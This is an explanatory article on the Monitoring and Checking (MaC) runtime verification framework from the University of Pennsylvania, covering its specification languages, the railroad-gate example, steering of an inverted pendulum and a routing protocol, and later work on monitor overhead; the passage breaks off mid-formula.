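# The Monitoring and Checking (MaC) framework and its part in runtime assurance

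## What problem was MaC built to solve?

The Monitoring and Checking framework, or MaC, is a set of languages and tools for checking a program against formally written requirements while the program runs. Insup Lee, Sampath Kannan, Oleg Sokolsky, Moonzoo Kim, Mahesh Viswanathan and, at the start, Hanêne Ben-Abdallah developed it at the University of Pennsylvania from the late 1990s. Its main implementation, Java-MaC, monitors Java programs and was among the first tools in the field now called runtime verification. MaC is also part of the history of runtime assurance, the practice of keeping a system safe even though some of its parts are too complex to verify beforehand. Such a system needs a monitor that detects trouble in time, and the MaC project worked out in detail what a monitor has to observe and how an engineer can define what counts as trouble.

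### Between proof and testing

In the 1990s, engineers had two established ways to gain confidence in a program, formal verification and testing. The first MaC paper, *A Monitoring and Checking Framework for Run-time Correctness Assurance* (Lee, Ben-Abdallah and colleagues, 1998), described the weaknesses of both.

In formal verification, an engineer describes a system and its requirements in mathematical notation, then proves that the system satisfies the requirements. A model checker does this by exploring every state the design can reach. The number of states grows so quickly with the size of the system (ten on/off variables have 1,024 combinations, thirty have more than a billion) that it limits how large a design the method can handle. A theorem prover avoids enumerating the states, but it needs a great deal of human guidance and gives no counterexample when the design is wrong. Lee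 and colleagues thought the most important objection to both techniques was that they verify a design rather than the code that runs. Code contains far more detail than the design and may not follow it strictly, so a programmer can introduce errors when implementing a verified design.

Testing works on the code directly, but only covers the inputs the testers choose. It is hard to find a small set of tests that will expose most faults with high probability. This is even harder for reactive programs, which keep interacting with their surroundings instead of computing one result. A tester can check a numerical routine by comparing its output with its input, but testing a traffic control system also requires checking when things happen.

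MaC's designers settled for a weaker goal than verification and testing, which both aim at the correctness of all possible executions. MaC checks only the current execution. This takes much less work, because the monitor follows only the path that the program actually takes, and it observes the real code running on real inputs. However, a run with no violations doesn't guarantee that later runs will be correct.

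A standard example in the MaC papers, a controller for the gate at a railway crossing, illustrates three terms used below. Suppose the gate must be down within 30 seconds of the command to close it, unless a command to open it comes first. The *trace* of an execution is the time-ordered record of observations taken from it, such as "close command at 12:00:00, gate down at 12:00:21". A *safety property* is a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. The 30-second limit is a safety property because once 31 seconds have passed with the gate still up and no command to open it, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The requirement that the gate *eventually* close is not a safety property, because the gate might still close however long one has waited. *Instrumentation* is code inserted into a program to report the data a monitor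 needs, such as an instruction that sends a message whenever the variable for the gate's position changes.

*Runtime verification* means checking one execution, as it happens or from a recording, against a precisely stated property. Comparing the gate's trace with the 30-second rule is an example. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013) defines *runtime assurance* as the ability to ensure the safe operation of a system with components that may not be sufficiently reliable or sufficiently verified. This depends on a mechanism that both detects potential problems and switches to a safe fallback. At the crossing, the fallback could be a simple backup that stops the train when the gate is slow.

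The early MaC papers use the term "runtime assurance" differently from the later literature. In *Runtime Assurance Based On Formal Specifications* (Lee, Kannan and colleagues, 1999), it means assurance that the current execution meets its requirements, which is runtime verification in the sense above. The paper mentions moving a faulty system back to a safe state only as future work.

The difference matters because of an objection to monitoring, that the harm may be done by the time a monitor reports a violation. Kim, Viswanathan and colleagues replied in *Formally Specified Monitoring of Temporal Properties* (1999) that the property can describe a danger instead of a disaster. For example, a monitor can raise an alarm when a crossing gate closes too slowly, and if the alarm comes early enough, the train's engineer can still stop short of the crossing. Twenty years later, in *A Retrospective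 Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, Kannan, Kim and colleagues conceded that their original vision "seems insufficient" for safety-critical systems, because an alarm during a mission may come too late for anyone to react.

### Checking an answer instead of a program

MaC started from program checking, an idea from theoretical computer science that Blum and Kannan introduced in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), some years before Kannan joined the project. They asked whether the answer a program has just given is correct, rather than whether the program is correct on every input. The first question is often much easier to answer, because checking a result can take less work than producing it.

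Checking a program's output can take less work than computing it, as sorting shows. Sorting a million different numbers by comparing pairs takes roughly twenty million comparisons. Checking that the output is in ascending order takes only 999,999, one for each pair of neighbouring numbers. The checker must also confirm that the output contains the same numbers as the input, because a faulty program could return the numbers from one to a million whatever it received. It can do this quickly by comparing randomised fingerprints of the two lists, with a small probability of error that the designer can make as low as necessary.

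The checker has to be faster than any correct program for the task. This saves time and also means that the checker must work differently from the program, so it cannot be a second copy with the same mistake.

Some members of the MaC team took this further under the same grant. *Spot-Checkers* (Ergün, Kannan and colleagues, 1999) gave a test for sorted lists that reads only a tiny part of the output. The test picks a random position and looks for the number there by binary search, which repeatedly halves the list and takes about twenty steps for a list of a million. In a sorted list the search always succeeds. Any two numbers that binary search can find must be in the right order, because at the point where their searches part, one is smaller than the middle element and the other is larger. All the findable numbers therefore form an increasing sequence. If the list is badly out of order,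 many numbers are not findable, and a modest number of random picks will probably hit one of them. The guarantee is weaker than that of a full check, since a list with only a few misplaced numbers may well pass.

In *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, Wasserman and Blum argued for building result checkers into working programs. They also proposed ways to adapt the checkers to real-time systems, such as preparing the necessary random bits in advance.

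### Programs with no final answer

The MaC team wanted to extend program checking to arbitrary programs, but the idea did not carry over directly. Program checking assumes a program that takes an input, returns an output and stops, so the checker needs to see only the input and output. A gate controller, however, runs for as long as the crossing is open, and its correctness depends on what it does during that time. A monitor therefore has to follow the values of variables inside the program as they change.

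A deeper difficulty was that nobody has a mathematical definition of what a gate controller should do. Sorting, by contrast, has a definition that is the same for every sorting program. Kannan and colleagues recall that the successful program checkers dealt with functions of this kind, such as the rank of a matrix or whether two graphs have the same structure. These functions also have internal consistencies that a checker can exploit. For example, if two graphs differ in structure, relabelling the points of one cannot make it match the other. A controller has no comparable properties. One could write out its correct behaviour step by step, but the result would amount to a second implementation, tied to the programming language and design choices of the first.

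The team took its notion of correctness from the temporal logics that model checkers already used. These are formal languages for statements about order in time, such as that a train never enters the crossing before the gate is down. A requirement in such a logic describes which sequences of abstract events are allowed but not how the program produces them, so the same requirement can apply to two quite different programs.

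This leaves a new gap between the requirement and the code. The requirement mentions a train in the crossing, while the program contains only a number, `train_position`. *Java-MaC* (Kim, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2004) gives a version of the example in which the train is in the crossing when this number is between 600 and 800. The team decided against trying to discover such links automatically and asked the programmer, who knows the code, to write them down. MaC has one language for these links (PEDL, the Primitive Event Definition Language) and another for the requirements (MEDL, the Meta Event Definition Language). From the two descriptions, it generates three runtime components: a filter, an event recognizer and a checker.

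The decision made the problem tractable, but it also means that the monitor's verdict is only as reliable as the written requirements. Lee and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that if the requirements define no event for an arithmetic error such as division by zero, the program can crash on one and the monitor may still report that the execution was correct. They assumed for the time being that unexpected events do not occur, or do no harm, and noted that complete guarantees would require dealing with them.

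The plan for MaC still included program checking. The 1998 paper presents as one of MaC's main advantages that the same monitor would judge both the sequence of events and the results of numerical computations, using a program checker for the results. In 1999 Kim and colleagues designed a special event for this, which recorded a method's arguments and return value, but they reported that the prototype did not yet support program checking. Kim, Kannan and colleagues (2001), in *Java-MaC*, did not include the event in their list of basic events available for Java programs. The tool thus took from program checking the general approach of judging each run on its own, more than the technique itself.

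### The project and its rivals

The US Office of Naval Research funded the work between 1997 and 2002, with the support of its official Ralph Wachter, as part of a larger university project on software verification with applications to computer security. The project's other participants included Andre Scedrov, John Mitchell, Ronitt Rubinfeld and Cynthia Dwork. The National Science Foundation and the research offices of the US Army and Air Force also supported the early work. Lee and his colleagues presented the framework at a Korea–US technical conference in October 1998, and two more papers followed in June 1999. Java-MaC appeared in July 2001 at the first workshop on runtime verification, and a longer journal article came out in 2004.

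Program monitoring existed before MaC, and so did the idea of describing a program's behaviour through abstract events. Kim and colleagues credit that idea to Bates and Wileden, whose 1983 work lacked a formal foundation. By the mid-1990s there were formal monitors, but each covered a limited kind of requirement. Sankar and Mandel monitored Ada programs against annotations that the programmer added to the code by hand in ANNA, a specification language. In the MaC team's view, this could check only constraints on Ada's own constructs, such as the permitted range of a type. Mok and Liu's monitor caught violations of timing constraints as early as possible and with little overhead, but it handled only timing. MaC was meant for safety requirements in general, including those that combine timing with the order of events.

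Two tools from the same period were more similar to MaC. Temporal Rover, a commercial tool, checked Java and C++ programs against formulas in linear temporal logic. Its users had to insert the probes into the source code by hand, whereas MaC inserted them automatically into the compiled program. ALAMO, a tool for C programs, also inserted probes automatically but had no formal language for high-level requirements.

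The tool most similar to MaC was Java PathExplorer, which Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu developed at NASA and presented at the same 2001 workshop. Kim and colleagues described it in 2004 as "very close in spirit" to their own tool. Like MaC, it automatically instrumented compiled Java code and checked its execution against requirements written in temporal logic. Unlike MaC, it also looked for signs of deadlocks and data races (clashes between parts of a program that run at the same time) that had not occurred in the observed run but could occur in another. MaC's distinguishing feature was its strict division between a language for the code and a language for the requirements, which its developers still regarded in 2019 as one of the project's most important insights.

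The RV conference, which grew out of the 2001 workshop, gave its 2019 Test of Time Award to the 2001 paper on Java-MaC. The award goes to papers at least ten years old that have had a high impact on the conference's community. A committee votes on a shortlist that automatically includes every paper with 50 or more citations, so the award is evidence of influence among researchers, not of faults caught in working systems. Havelund and Roşu won the 2018 award for Java PathExplorer.

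## How does MaC turn a written requirement into a running check?

In 1999 Kim and colleagues published the whole railroad gate example, from the Java code to the formal requirement. The controller's `gatePosition` variable can be up, down or in transit, and its two methods (named procedures) are `open()` and `close()`. The requirement is the 30-second limit on closing the gate.

### The two scripts

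The PEDL script connects three abstract names to this code. In shortened form:

```
event OpenGate     = startM(open)
event CloseGate    = startM(close)
condition GateDown = (gatePosition == GATE_DOWN)
```

Here `startM` stands for the instant at which the program enters a method. The script also lists the variables and methods to watch, and the names that the MEDL script may use. The MEDL script then states the requirement:

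```
CloseGate -> lastClose := time(CloseGate)

property GateClosing =
   [CloseGate when !GateDown, OpenGate || start(GateDown))
      => lastClose + 30 > currentTime
```

The first line stores the time of the latest close command. The expression in brackets describes an interval that begins when a close command comes while the gate is not down (`!` means "not") and ends when an open command comes or (`||`) the gate reaches the bottom. The arrow `=>` means "implies", so throughout this interval, less than 30 seconds must have passed since the latest close command.

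Because the scripts are separate, an engineer can also see what to change later. As Kannan and colleagues point out, a new requirement that uses only existing events needs no new instrumentation. If it needs an event that PEDL doesn't define yet, the missing definition shows what else the monitor has to observe.

### Events and conditions

In MaC, an event occurs at an instant and a condition holds over a period of time. *Run-time verification* (Lee, Sammapun and Sokolsky, 2006) gives the Hundred Years' War as an example of a condition and its battles as examples of events, although a real battle takes some time.

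The distinction between events and conditions matters because a requirement should hold at every moment, but the monitor receives messages only now and then. Between messages, the lack of a message about a close command means that no close command is occurring, while the lack of a message about the gate's position means that the position has not changed. A logic with only one kind of statement would provide no way to choose between these rules, which is one reason MaC separates events from conditions. The rule for conditions is safe only if the instrumentation never misses a change.

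Four operators connect events and conditions:

| Expression | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `start(c)` | event | condition c becomes true |
| `end(c)` | event | condition c becomes false |
| `e when c` | event | e occurs while c is true |
| `[e1, e2)` | condition | true from e1 until just before e2 |

The round bracket in the last expression matters for the gate because it makes the interval false at the instant e2 occurs. *Run-Time Checking of Dynamic Properties* (Sokolsky, Sammapun and colleagues, 2005) formally defines the interval as true at time *t* if e1 occurred at some time up to *t* and e2 has not occurred since, up to and including *t*.

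A condition can also be undefined, for example when it refers to a variable that has no value yet. From 2001, the published logic had a third truth value for this. An undefined condition joined by "and" to a false one gives false, and joined to a true one gives undefined. With "or", a true condition makes the result true, and a false one leaves it undefined. The negation of an undefined condition is also undefined. If `gatePosition` were still undefined at the first close command, `!GateDown` would be undefined too, so the event `CloseGate when !GateDown` would not occur and the 30-second check would not begin. A specification can test for this with the operator `defined(c)`.

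The logic alone cannot count events or compare times. MEDL therefore has auxiliary variables, such as `lastClose`, which belong to the monitor and change when a chosen event occurs. With a counter, an engineer can require that a gate be serviced every 1,000 crossings. Finally, the engineer marks some conditions as safety properties, which must always be true, or some events as alarms, which must never occur. The two forms are equivalent, so the engineer can use whichever is more convenient.

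### From the program to the checker

Before the program runs, Java-MaC compiles the two scripts and inserts small pieces of instrumentation, called probes, into the program's bytecode. Bytecode is the compiled form of a Java program, so the tool does not need the source code. The probes make up most of the filter, which also includes a separate thread (a strand of execution within the program) that sends their reports to the event recognizer.

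For the gate, Java-MaC puts probes at the start and end of `open()` and `close()`, and at every bytecode instruction that may change `gatePosition`. When the program changes `gatePosition` to `GATE_DOWN`, the probe sends the new value to the event recognizer, which keeps a table of current values. The recognizer re-evaluates the PEDL definitions and detects that `GateDown` has changed from false to true. It sends this change and its timestamp to the checker, which evaluates the MEDL property. If `gatePosition` changes from up to in transit, `GateDown` stays false and the checker receives nothing.

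The team limited PEDL to statements about the program's current state so that the recognizer could work quickly. They also kept the recognizer out of the monitored program to reduce interference, and the program keeps running while the recognizer and checker run.

Finding every change to a variable is hard because several references in a Java program can lead to the same object. For example, a station program might refer to one gate object as both `station.mainGate` and `line.gates.first`. An instruction can then change the gate's position through the second reference, even though the PEDL script names only the first. One generally can't tell from the code which references will lead to the same object.

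As Kim and colleagues describe in their 2004 paper, Java-MaC solves this by keeping a table of the memory addresses of monitored objects and inserting a probe at every instruction that could change the variable, whatever path the program uses. The probe looks up the object's address in the table and sends a report only if it finds a match. This works as long as the references in the declared path do not change after the program first sets them. If `station.mainGate` later pointed to a different gate, the monitor would still track the old one. Java-MaC also monitors only simple values such as numbers, because monitoring a whole object would require a report whenever anything it refers to changed.

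In a program with several threads, the monitor can receive changes in the wrong order. For example, one thread might set `x` to 10 and pause before its probe has sent the report, while another sets `y` to 20 and reports at once. If the second thread had changed `x` instead, the monitor could miss the value 10. Java-MaC can prevent both problems with a lock, which a thread must hold while it changes a monitored variable and reports the change. Because locks take time, the user switches them on only for programs that need them.

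Another option, value abstraction, reduces the number of messages. If the PEDL script only compares a variable with constants, the probe can make the comparisons itself and send an update only when one of the results changes. The probe would then send no update when `gatePosition` changes from up to in transit. In *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring*, Kim, Kannan and colleagues (2002) call such an abstraction valid if the updates it removes cannot affect the evaluation of any requirement. Java-MaC does not apply value abstraction to variables in more complicated expressions, such as `y > 2*z + 3`, because the probe would have to do too much work.

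The running check depends on the probes being correct. *Formalizing Java-MaC* (2003) gives a mathematical model of the tool for a realistic subset of Java and sketches a correctness result for a simple way of inserting probes. This work gives the approach some support but falls far short of proving the whole tool correct.

### Three runs of the gate

Whether the gate script catches a slow gate depends on the variable `currentTime`. The filter sends messages to the checker through the event recognizer, and `currentTime` holds the timestamp of the last one, so it does not advance between messages.

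The order in which the checker updates its variables also matters. The 1999 prototype updated auxiliary variables only after it had evaluated all events and conditions. With the script as printed, this order would cause a false alarm. When a close command arrives, the interval begins immediately, but `lastClose` still contains the time of the previous close command. If that was ten minutes ago, the 30 seconds seem to have already passed. Later versions of MEDL distinguish a variable's old value from its new one. The runs below assume that `lastClose` changes first, as the engineer presumably intended. The times are invented, and in each run the program calls `close()` at 12:00:00 with the gate up.

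In a normal run, the close command starts the interval and sets the deadline to 12:00:30. The gate is down at 12:00:18. The message that it is down ends the interval, so the checker correctly reports nothing.

Now suppose the gate jams and never closes. The program sends no further messages, so `currentTime` stays at 12:00:00. That is earlier than 12:00:30, and the property remains true while no messages arrive. Even the next command would not reveal the fault, because an open command would end the interval and a second close command would give the gate another 30 seconds.

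If the gate instead closes after 35 seconds, with no message in between, the checker never reports the fault. The message at 12:00:35 moves `currentTime` past the deadline, but it also records that the gate is down, which ends the interval at that instant. The property applies only during the interval, so it is true. A message at 12:00:32 would have revealed the fault, because the deadline would have passed while the interval was still open. The script passes on only the two commands and changes in `GateDown`, so the engineer would have to add another event to produce such a message.

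The MaC team recognised that a check can miss a violation. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a train stops in the crossing, and a rule comparing its entry and exit times raises no alarm because the train never leaves. Kannan and colleagues also note that a violation may be detected late, or never if observations stop.

An engineer can fix part of the gate script in ordinary MEDL. An alarm that occurs when the gate reaches the bottom more than 30 seconds after `lastClose` would catch the gate that takes 35 seconds, but not the one that jams. To catch both, something has to trigger the check when the 30 seconds run out.

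*RT-MaC* (Sammapun, Lee and Sokolsky, 2005) added intervals with a time limit to the language. When an interval starts, the checker sends the deadline to the monitored system, which sets a timer and sends a message back when it expires. The timer runs on the monitored machine because the requirement refers to that machine's clock, and the checker's clock may run at a different speed. For the gate, the checker would receive the timer's message shortly after 12:00:30 and report the fault in both runs. A slow network delays the report but doesn't change the verdict. If the whole machine fails, however, the timer fails too, and the checker would need its own clock to detect that messages had stopped.

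### Cost and limits of the method

Java-MaC turns the scripts into a graph in which each event, condition and operator is a node. A condition's node holds its current value and an event's node holds the time of its last occurrence, so the checker doesn't store the trace. When a message arrives, the checker updates the nodes it affects directly and then works upwards, evaluating each node at most once. The time per observation is therefore at most proportional to the size of the specification, however long the program has been running. The checker's memory use is also proportional to the size of the specification.

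Not every specification language allows this. In their 2002 paper, Kim and colleagues considered process algebras, which describe a system as several processes running side by side. They proved that deciding whether such a description permits a given trace is NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known. The proof translates a logical puzzle into a set of processes. Each process makes a hidden choice between true and false, and the system can produce a certain trace only if some combination of choices solves the puzzle. A checker that has only the trace may have to search through many combinations. A MEDL checker avoids this search because it has no hidden choices to reconstruct.

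Any monitor is also limited in what it can detect, however much time it has. It observes only finitely many steps, so it can detect violations only of safety properties. Kim and colleagues showed that for some safety properties, no monitor can detect every violation. Suppose a trace begins with the text of a computer program and an input for it, then repeats the letter b forever. The property allows the trace only if the program would eventually stop on that input. If the program would run forever, the trace violates the property as soon as the first b appears, so this is a safety property. But to detect every violation, a monitor would have to recognise every program that runs forever on its given input, and Turing proved that no general method can do this.

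MEDL reaches this limit. According to Kannan and colleagues, MaC can detect violations of every safety property for which a computer can decide whether a finite trace already breaks it. This result is about the language, though, and assumes that the trace contains the necessary observations. The gate that takes 35 seconds breaks a simple safety property, but the original script doesn't detect the violation.

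### Disputed choices in the language

Many engineers would rather write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), which is better known than MEDL and has operators about the future, such as "eventually" and "until". MEDL's interval operator refers only to the past. The team's main argument for this was that detecting violations of safety properties doesn't require reasoning about what might happen next. Using only the past also keeps the amount of computation low. The restriction doesn't reduce expressive power, since, as Roşu showed in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, every safety property can be written as a statement about the past that must always be true.

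The team acknowledged in 2019 that LTL has advantages. Later researchers found elegant ways to check it on unfinished traces, with "not yet known" as a possible verdict. A monitor built this way can also confirm that a requirement is satisfied whatever happens next, and can then be switched off. It is often harder to tell when a monitor can be switched off if its formulas are about the past. This hardly matters for a gate controller that must obey the same rule all day, but it would matter for a requirement that a program needs to fulfil only once.

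MEDL mixes logic with commands that update variables. Without these commands, it could not count or remember times, and it could express far fewer properties. But the reader of a script has to follow the values of the variables as well as the logic, and Kannan and colleagues concede that this can make a property harder to understand. For example, the meaning of the gate script depends on whether `lastClose` changes before or after the checker evaluates the property. Commands can also create circular definitions, in which an event changes a variable that helps to define the same event. The team extended MEDL's rules to detect such loops and reject scripts that contain them.

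### Objects that come and go

The original MEDL suits a system whose parts are known in advance. If there are two crossings, an engineer can write the gate property once for each. But trains arrive and leave while the monitor is running, so the engineer can't write a property for each train beforehand.

Sokolsky and colleagues extended the logic to cover such cases in 2005. A property can apply to every train in a set, with one event adding trains to the set and another removing them. The checker creates a copy of the property when a train arrives and frees the memory when the train leaves. A property can also use the latest value carried by an event, such as a speed reading. The checker has to store these values separately for each train, or a reading from a slow train could hide that another is going too fast.

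Unlike the original language, the extension has no fixed memory limit. If a property covers all objects of one kind and, nested within that, all objects of another, the checker may need an entry for every pair. In the worst case, memory grows with the length of the trace raised to the power of the number of nested levels. Sokolsky and colleagues report that most properties they met in practice had very few levels, and Lee and colleagues wrote in 2006 that a simpler version of the extension had been sufficient. The Pennsylvania group later returned to such properties with another language, SMEDL, in *Runtime verification of parametric properties using SMEDL* (Zhang, Kaur and colleagues, 2019).

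## What did MaC show when it was applied?

Between 1999 and 2004, the MaC team reported trials on a simulated swarm of small aircraft, a network protocol, and an inverted pendulum (a standard laboratory problem in which a moving cart balances a rod upright). MaC reported faults in all three trials, and in the swarm and pendulum trials it also changed what the running program did.

### Faults in a routing protocol

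Ad Hoc On-Demand Distance Vector routing (AODV) lets moving radios pass messages through one another without a fixed network. Each radio, or node, stores the next node on the route to each destination, the number of hops to get there, and a sequence number that shows how recent this information is. *Verisim* (Bhargavan, Gunter and colleagues, 2002) checked an implementation of AODV that the Monarch group at Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the network simulator NS. The simulator already recorded every packet, so *Verisim* needed only MaC's checker, which read the recorded trace after each run.

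One requirement was that routes never form loops, in which a message could circle without arriving. The MEDL script tested this indirectly, by checking that whenever node A sends messages through node B, B's information about the destination is more recent than A's, or equally recent with B closer to the destination. A loop would break this rule. Information can't keep getting more recent all the way round, so it would have to be equally recent at every node. Each node would then have to be closer to the destination than the one before it, which is also impossible in a loop.

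Bhargavan and colleagues simulated five nodes, one of which moved out of range and later came back while three others sent it a total of 1,000 packets. The first run produced 220 alarms. They fixed the cause of the first alarm, reran the simulation and repeated this until they had removed three errors, rewriting 18 lines of code in total. The first was a simple error in which a destination gave its distance from itself as one hop instead of zero. In the second, a node announcing a lost route did not increase the sequence number. The third was more serious because nodes that had lost a route still answered requests as if they had one, which created actual loops.

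The code was an early version known to contain bugs, but the team's manual analysis of earlier simulations had missed both the loops and the errors behind them. The one alarm that remained after the repairs was false. It occurred because a lower layer of the network software had held back a packet that the MEDL script assumed the node had already processed.

The checker was too slow for a larger simulation of 50 nodes. NS produced the trace of 6.4 million events in about 87 minutes, but Bhargavan and colleagues estimated from a four-day run that checking one fairly simple property would take more than 100 days. A MEDL check takes longer as the specification grows, and a rule about every pair of 50 nodes amounts to 2,500 separate rules. The team reduced the time to 51 seconds by deleting events irrelevant to the property and checking only five nodes. Deleting those events does not affect the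 result, but checking only five nodes can miss an error elsewhere in the network.

### From alarms to steering

*Distributed Spatial Control and Global Monitoring of Mobile Agents* (Gordon, Spears and colleagues, 1999) simulated 150 micro air vehicles that had to form a hexagonal grid, which could one day serve as a large radar antenna. Each vehicle moved away from neighbours closer than a set distance R, moved towards those further away, and ignored any beyond 1.5R. In a finished grid, a vehicle's neighbours are either about R away or almost at the same spot, because several vehicles can share a point. The checker therefore received an alert when a neighbour was between 0.25R and 0.75R away, or between 1.25R and 1.5R. It averaged the number of alerts over three time intervals and raised an alarm if the average exceeded the previous average by more than 15% plus 100.

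The alerts became less frequent as the grid formed. The researchers then simulated a blast on one side, which caused enough alerts to set off the alarm. The monitor sent all vehicles a command to stop repelling one another for three intervals, so that they drew together before spreading out again. To judge the result, the researchers counted the points along each side of the largest perfect hexagon within the grid. Over ten runs, the blast reduced this number by 1.8 on average, and after the response it was only 0.6 below its original value.

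This comparison did not include swarms given the same time to recover unaided, although Gordon and colleagues found that the dent from a blast typically persisted. Alert frequency is not evidence that the response worked, because alerts became less frequent again after a blast with or without it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that their alert rule does not necessarily enforce a hexagonal grid.

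The MaC team called this kind of response *steering*. The checker triggers an action in the running program after an event or alarm. Sokolsky, Kannan and colleagues described the mechanism in 1999 in *Steering of Real-Time Systems Based on Monitoring and Checking*. The engineer writes a third script in the Steering Action Definition Language (SADL), which defines each action as a method call or a new value for a variable and specifies where in the program it may happen. For the swarm, this was just before the program updated a vehicle's position. The timing matters because the program could otherwise overwrite the change immediately, or the change could disrupt a calculation in progress. When the checker requests an action, a component called the injector sets a flag inside the program. Extra code at the permitted points tests the flag and carries out the action.

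Sokolsky and colleagues intended steering for programs that were already mostly correct, and noted that it can't reverse a catastrophic failure. The effects of changing a running program are also hard to predict. Twenty years later, Kannan and colleagues wrote that there was still no general theory for this.

### The cost of monitoring

In their 2004 paper, Kim and colleagues gave sizes and overheads for these trials and for an earlier pendulum that existed only in simulation:

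| Program | Program size | Specification size | Size overhead | Running-time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm simulation | 41 KB | 1.5 KB | 2.5% | – |
| AODV | 230 KB | 56 KB | 0.1% | – |
| Simulated pendulum | 980 KB | 3 KB | 0.2% | 1% |
| Real pendulum | 48 KB | 3 KB | 0.1% | – |

The MaC case studies reported a running-time overhead only for the simulated pendulum. The swarm and the real pendulum ran on timers and slept between tasks, so the extra work took up time when they would otherwise have been idle. Running-time overhead was not an issue for AODV because the checker worked on a recorded trace.

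All four programs were smaller than one megabyte, and only one controlled a physical device. MaC's developers also took part in every trial. The results therefore give little indication of how MaC would perform on large commercial software or when used by other engineers.

Part of Java-MaC's overhead comes from sending data out of the program. One of several ways it can reduce this is to replace the timestamp on each report with a one-byte signal sent at regular intervals. A report consists of one byte that identifies the variable and up to eight bytes for its value, so an eight-byte timestamp would take up between 47% and 80% of the message. With 1,000 reports a second and a signal every 100 milliseconds, the timing data shrinks from 8,000 bytes a second to 10. The recorded times can then be wrong by up to 100 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a gate with a 30-second limit but would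 matter for a controller that acts every 20 milliseconds.

Value abstraction also reduces the traffic, because a probe sends a value only when the value crosses a threshold that the PEDL script tests.

*An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024) later found that instrumenting programs in advance, as Java-MaC does, greatly reduced the overhead in many projects where it was possible.

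Java-MaC collects reports in a buffer and sends them together because each transmission has a fixed overhead. Kim and colleagues noted that a larger buffer can delay the verdict but does not make it less correct. This delay was the main problem in the pendulum trial.

### The inverted pendulum

*Monitoring, Checking, and Steering of Real-Time Systems* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2002) describes a test of steering on real hardware. A motor drove a cart along a track, and a rod on the cart could swing freely. Every 20 milliseconds, a program read the cart's position and the rod's angle and sent a voltage to the motor to keep the rod upright.

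The design followed the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described in 2001. Simplex pairs an experimental controller, which may perform better but could misbehave, with a safety controller that engineers already understand well. If the experimental controller fails, the system falls back on the safety controller. Steering is also more predictable because its only action is to hand control to the safety controller.

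In the trial, the control program contained both controllers but relied on MaC to decide when to switch. The checker received the angle, position and voltage, and estimated how fast the cart and rod were moving from the difference between successive readings. It then tested whether the cart was near the end of the track and whether the voltage was out of range for the current state. If either became true while the experimental controller was in charge, the checker requested this action from the SADL script:

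```
steering action change2SC =
   { call (IP:dm).setSC(); } before read DecisionModule:volts;
```

The method `setSC()` switches control to the safety controller. In Java-MaC, the second half of the line allows the program to make this call whenever it is about to read the variable `volts`.

The researchers first ran the safety controller alone to see whether monitoring would disturb it. Monitoring raised the average computing time per control cycle more than sixfold, from 27.7 to 176.7 microseconds. This was still less than 1% of the 20 milliseconds available, and the pendulum stayed upright. The same slowdown would be a serious problem for a program with little idle time.

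The researchers then installed a faulty controller. It copied the safety controller for a fixed time, then kept sending the motor the same random voltage, which pushed the cart in one direction. In every run, the checker detected the fault and the safety controller took over in time to keep the pendulum upright and the cart on the track. For longer tests, the researchers added a second steering action that put the faulty controller back in charge after a set time. The system also recovered from each repeated fault.

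The switch was slow, however. The full cycle of monitoring, checking and steering took 320 milliseconds on average, so about 16 faulty values reached the motor before the safety controller took over. The delay also varied. Kim and colleagues give a standard deviation of almost 84,000 but no unit. If they meant microseconds, that is just under 84 milliseconds. The pendulum moved slowly enough for the switch to work despite the delay, but it might have come too late for a system with faster dynamics.

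Most of the delay came from the buffer. One control cycle produced too little data to fill it, so the reports waited inside the program until later cycles added more. The researchers planned to let users choose the buffer size or switch buffering off. In preliminary tests without buffering, steering took less than one control cycle, but the researchers published no detailed measurements. They tested only one kind of fault and did not report the number of runs.

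### Should the program wait for the checker?

Even without a buffer, a faulty value could have reached the motor because the monitoring was *asynchronous*, meaning the program kept running while the checker worked. In *synchronous* monitoring, the program waits for the checker's result and can block a faulty value.

The MaC team chose asynchronous monitoring to disturb the program's timing as little as possible. Their early estimates also suggested that waiting for the checker would make steering too slow. By 2002 they had made the tool much faster, and the pendulum results encouraged them to start work on synchronous steering.

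In 2019, Kannan and colleagues judged that the focus on asynchronous monitoring "was not completely justified". Synchronous monitoring had proved useful for security requirements and for checking timing in real time. Asynchronous monitoring did not always save time either, because the program still has to store and send each observation, which can take longer than checking it immediately.

The Pennsylvania group had already seen this with SMEDL, its later monitoring language. In *SMEDL* (2016), Zhang, Gebhard and Sokolsky monitored simulated robots that searched a map for targets. On the smallest map, checking each robot's behaviour synchronously added 3.2% to the running time, while communicating with a separate monitor that only collected statistics added 6%. They had not expected this result, and concluded that a separate monitor makes sense only when the check involves complex computation.

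Zhang, Eakman and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Monitor Deployment for Runtime Verification of Large Scale Software*, showed how engineers could write a monitor's logic once and decide separately whether the program should wait for it. They used SMEDL on a target-tracking application that BAE Systems had developed over more than 15 years. This setting was much closer to industrial practice than the original MaC trials. The application estimates the paths of moving objects from sensor readings. The true paths are unknown during operation, so some monitors looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as a change in how long the application could follow an object. Zhang and colleagues warned that these monitors could miss faults, and that others, which looked for specific known faults, could raise false alarms. They did not report how often either happened.

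A year later, in *Overhead-aware deployment of runtime monitors*, Zhang, Eakman and colleagues proposed a way to calculate which arrangement adds less overhead, by comparing the time needed for one checking step with the time needed to send one message. In one test, a monitor checked the format of incoming sensor messages, and sending a message took about 16 times as long as a checking step. Synchronous monitoring added less than 5% to the running time, and asynchronous monitoring added about 20%.

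A mixed arrangement can also save time. Another monitor for the tracking application had a simple front end and a second part that calculated averages. Half of the incoming events were track reports, all of which the front end passed on. The other half were detections, and for every hundred of these it sent a single message. If the front end runs synchronously, each event costs one checking step and an average of 0.505 messages (0.5 for track reports and 0.005 for detections). A fully asynchronous monitor sends one message per event, so the mixed arrangement is cheaper when

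*t*ₛ + 0.505 *t*ₘ < *t*ₘ

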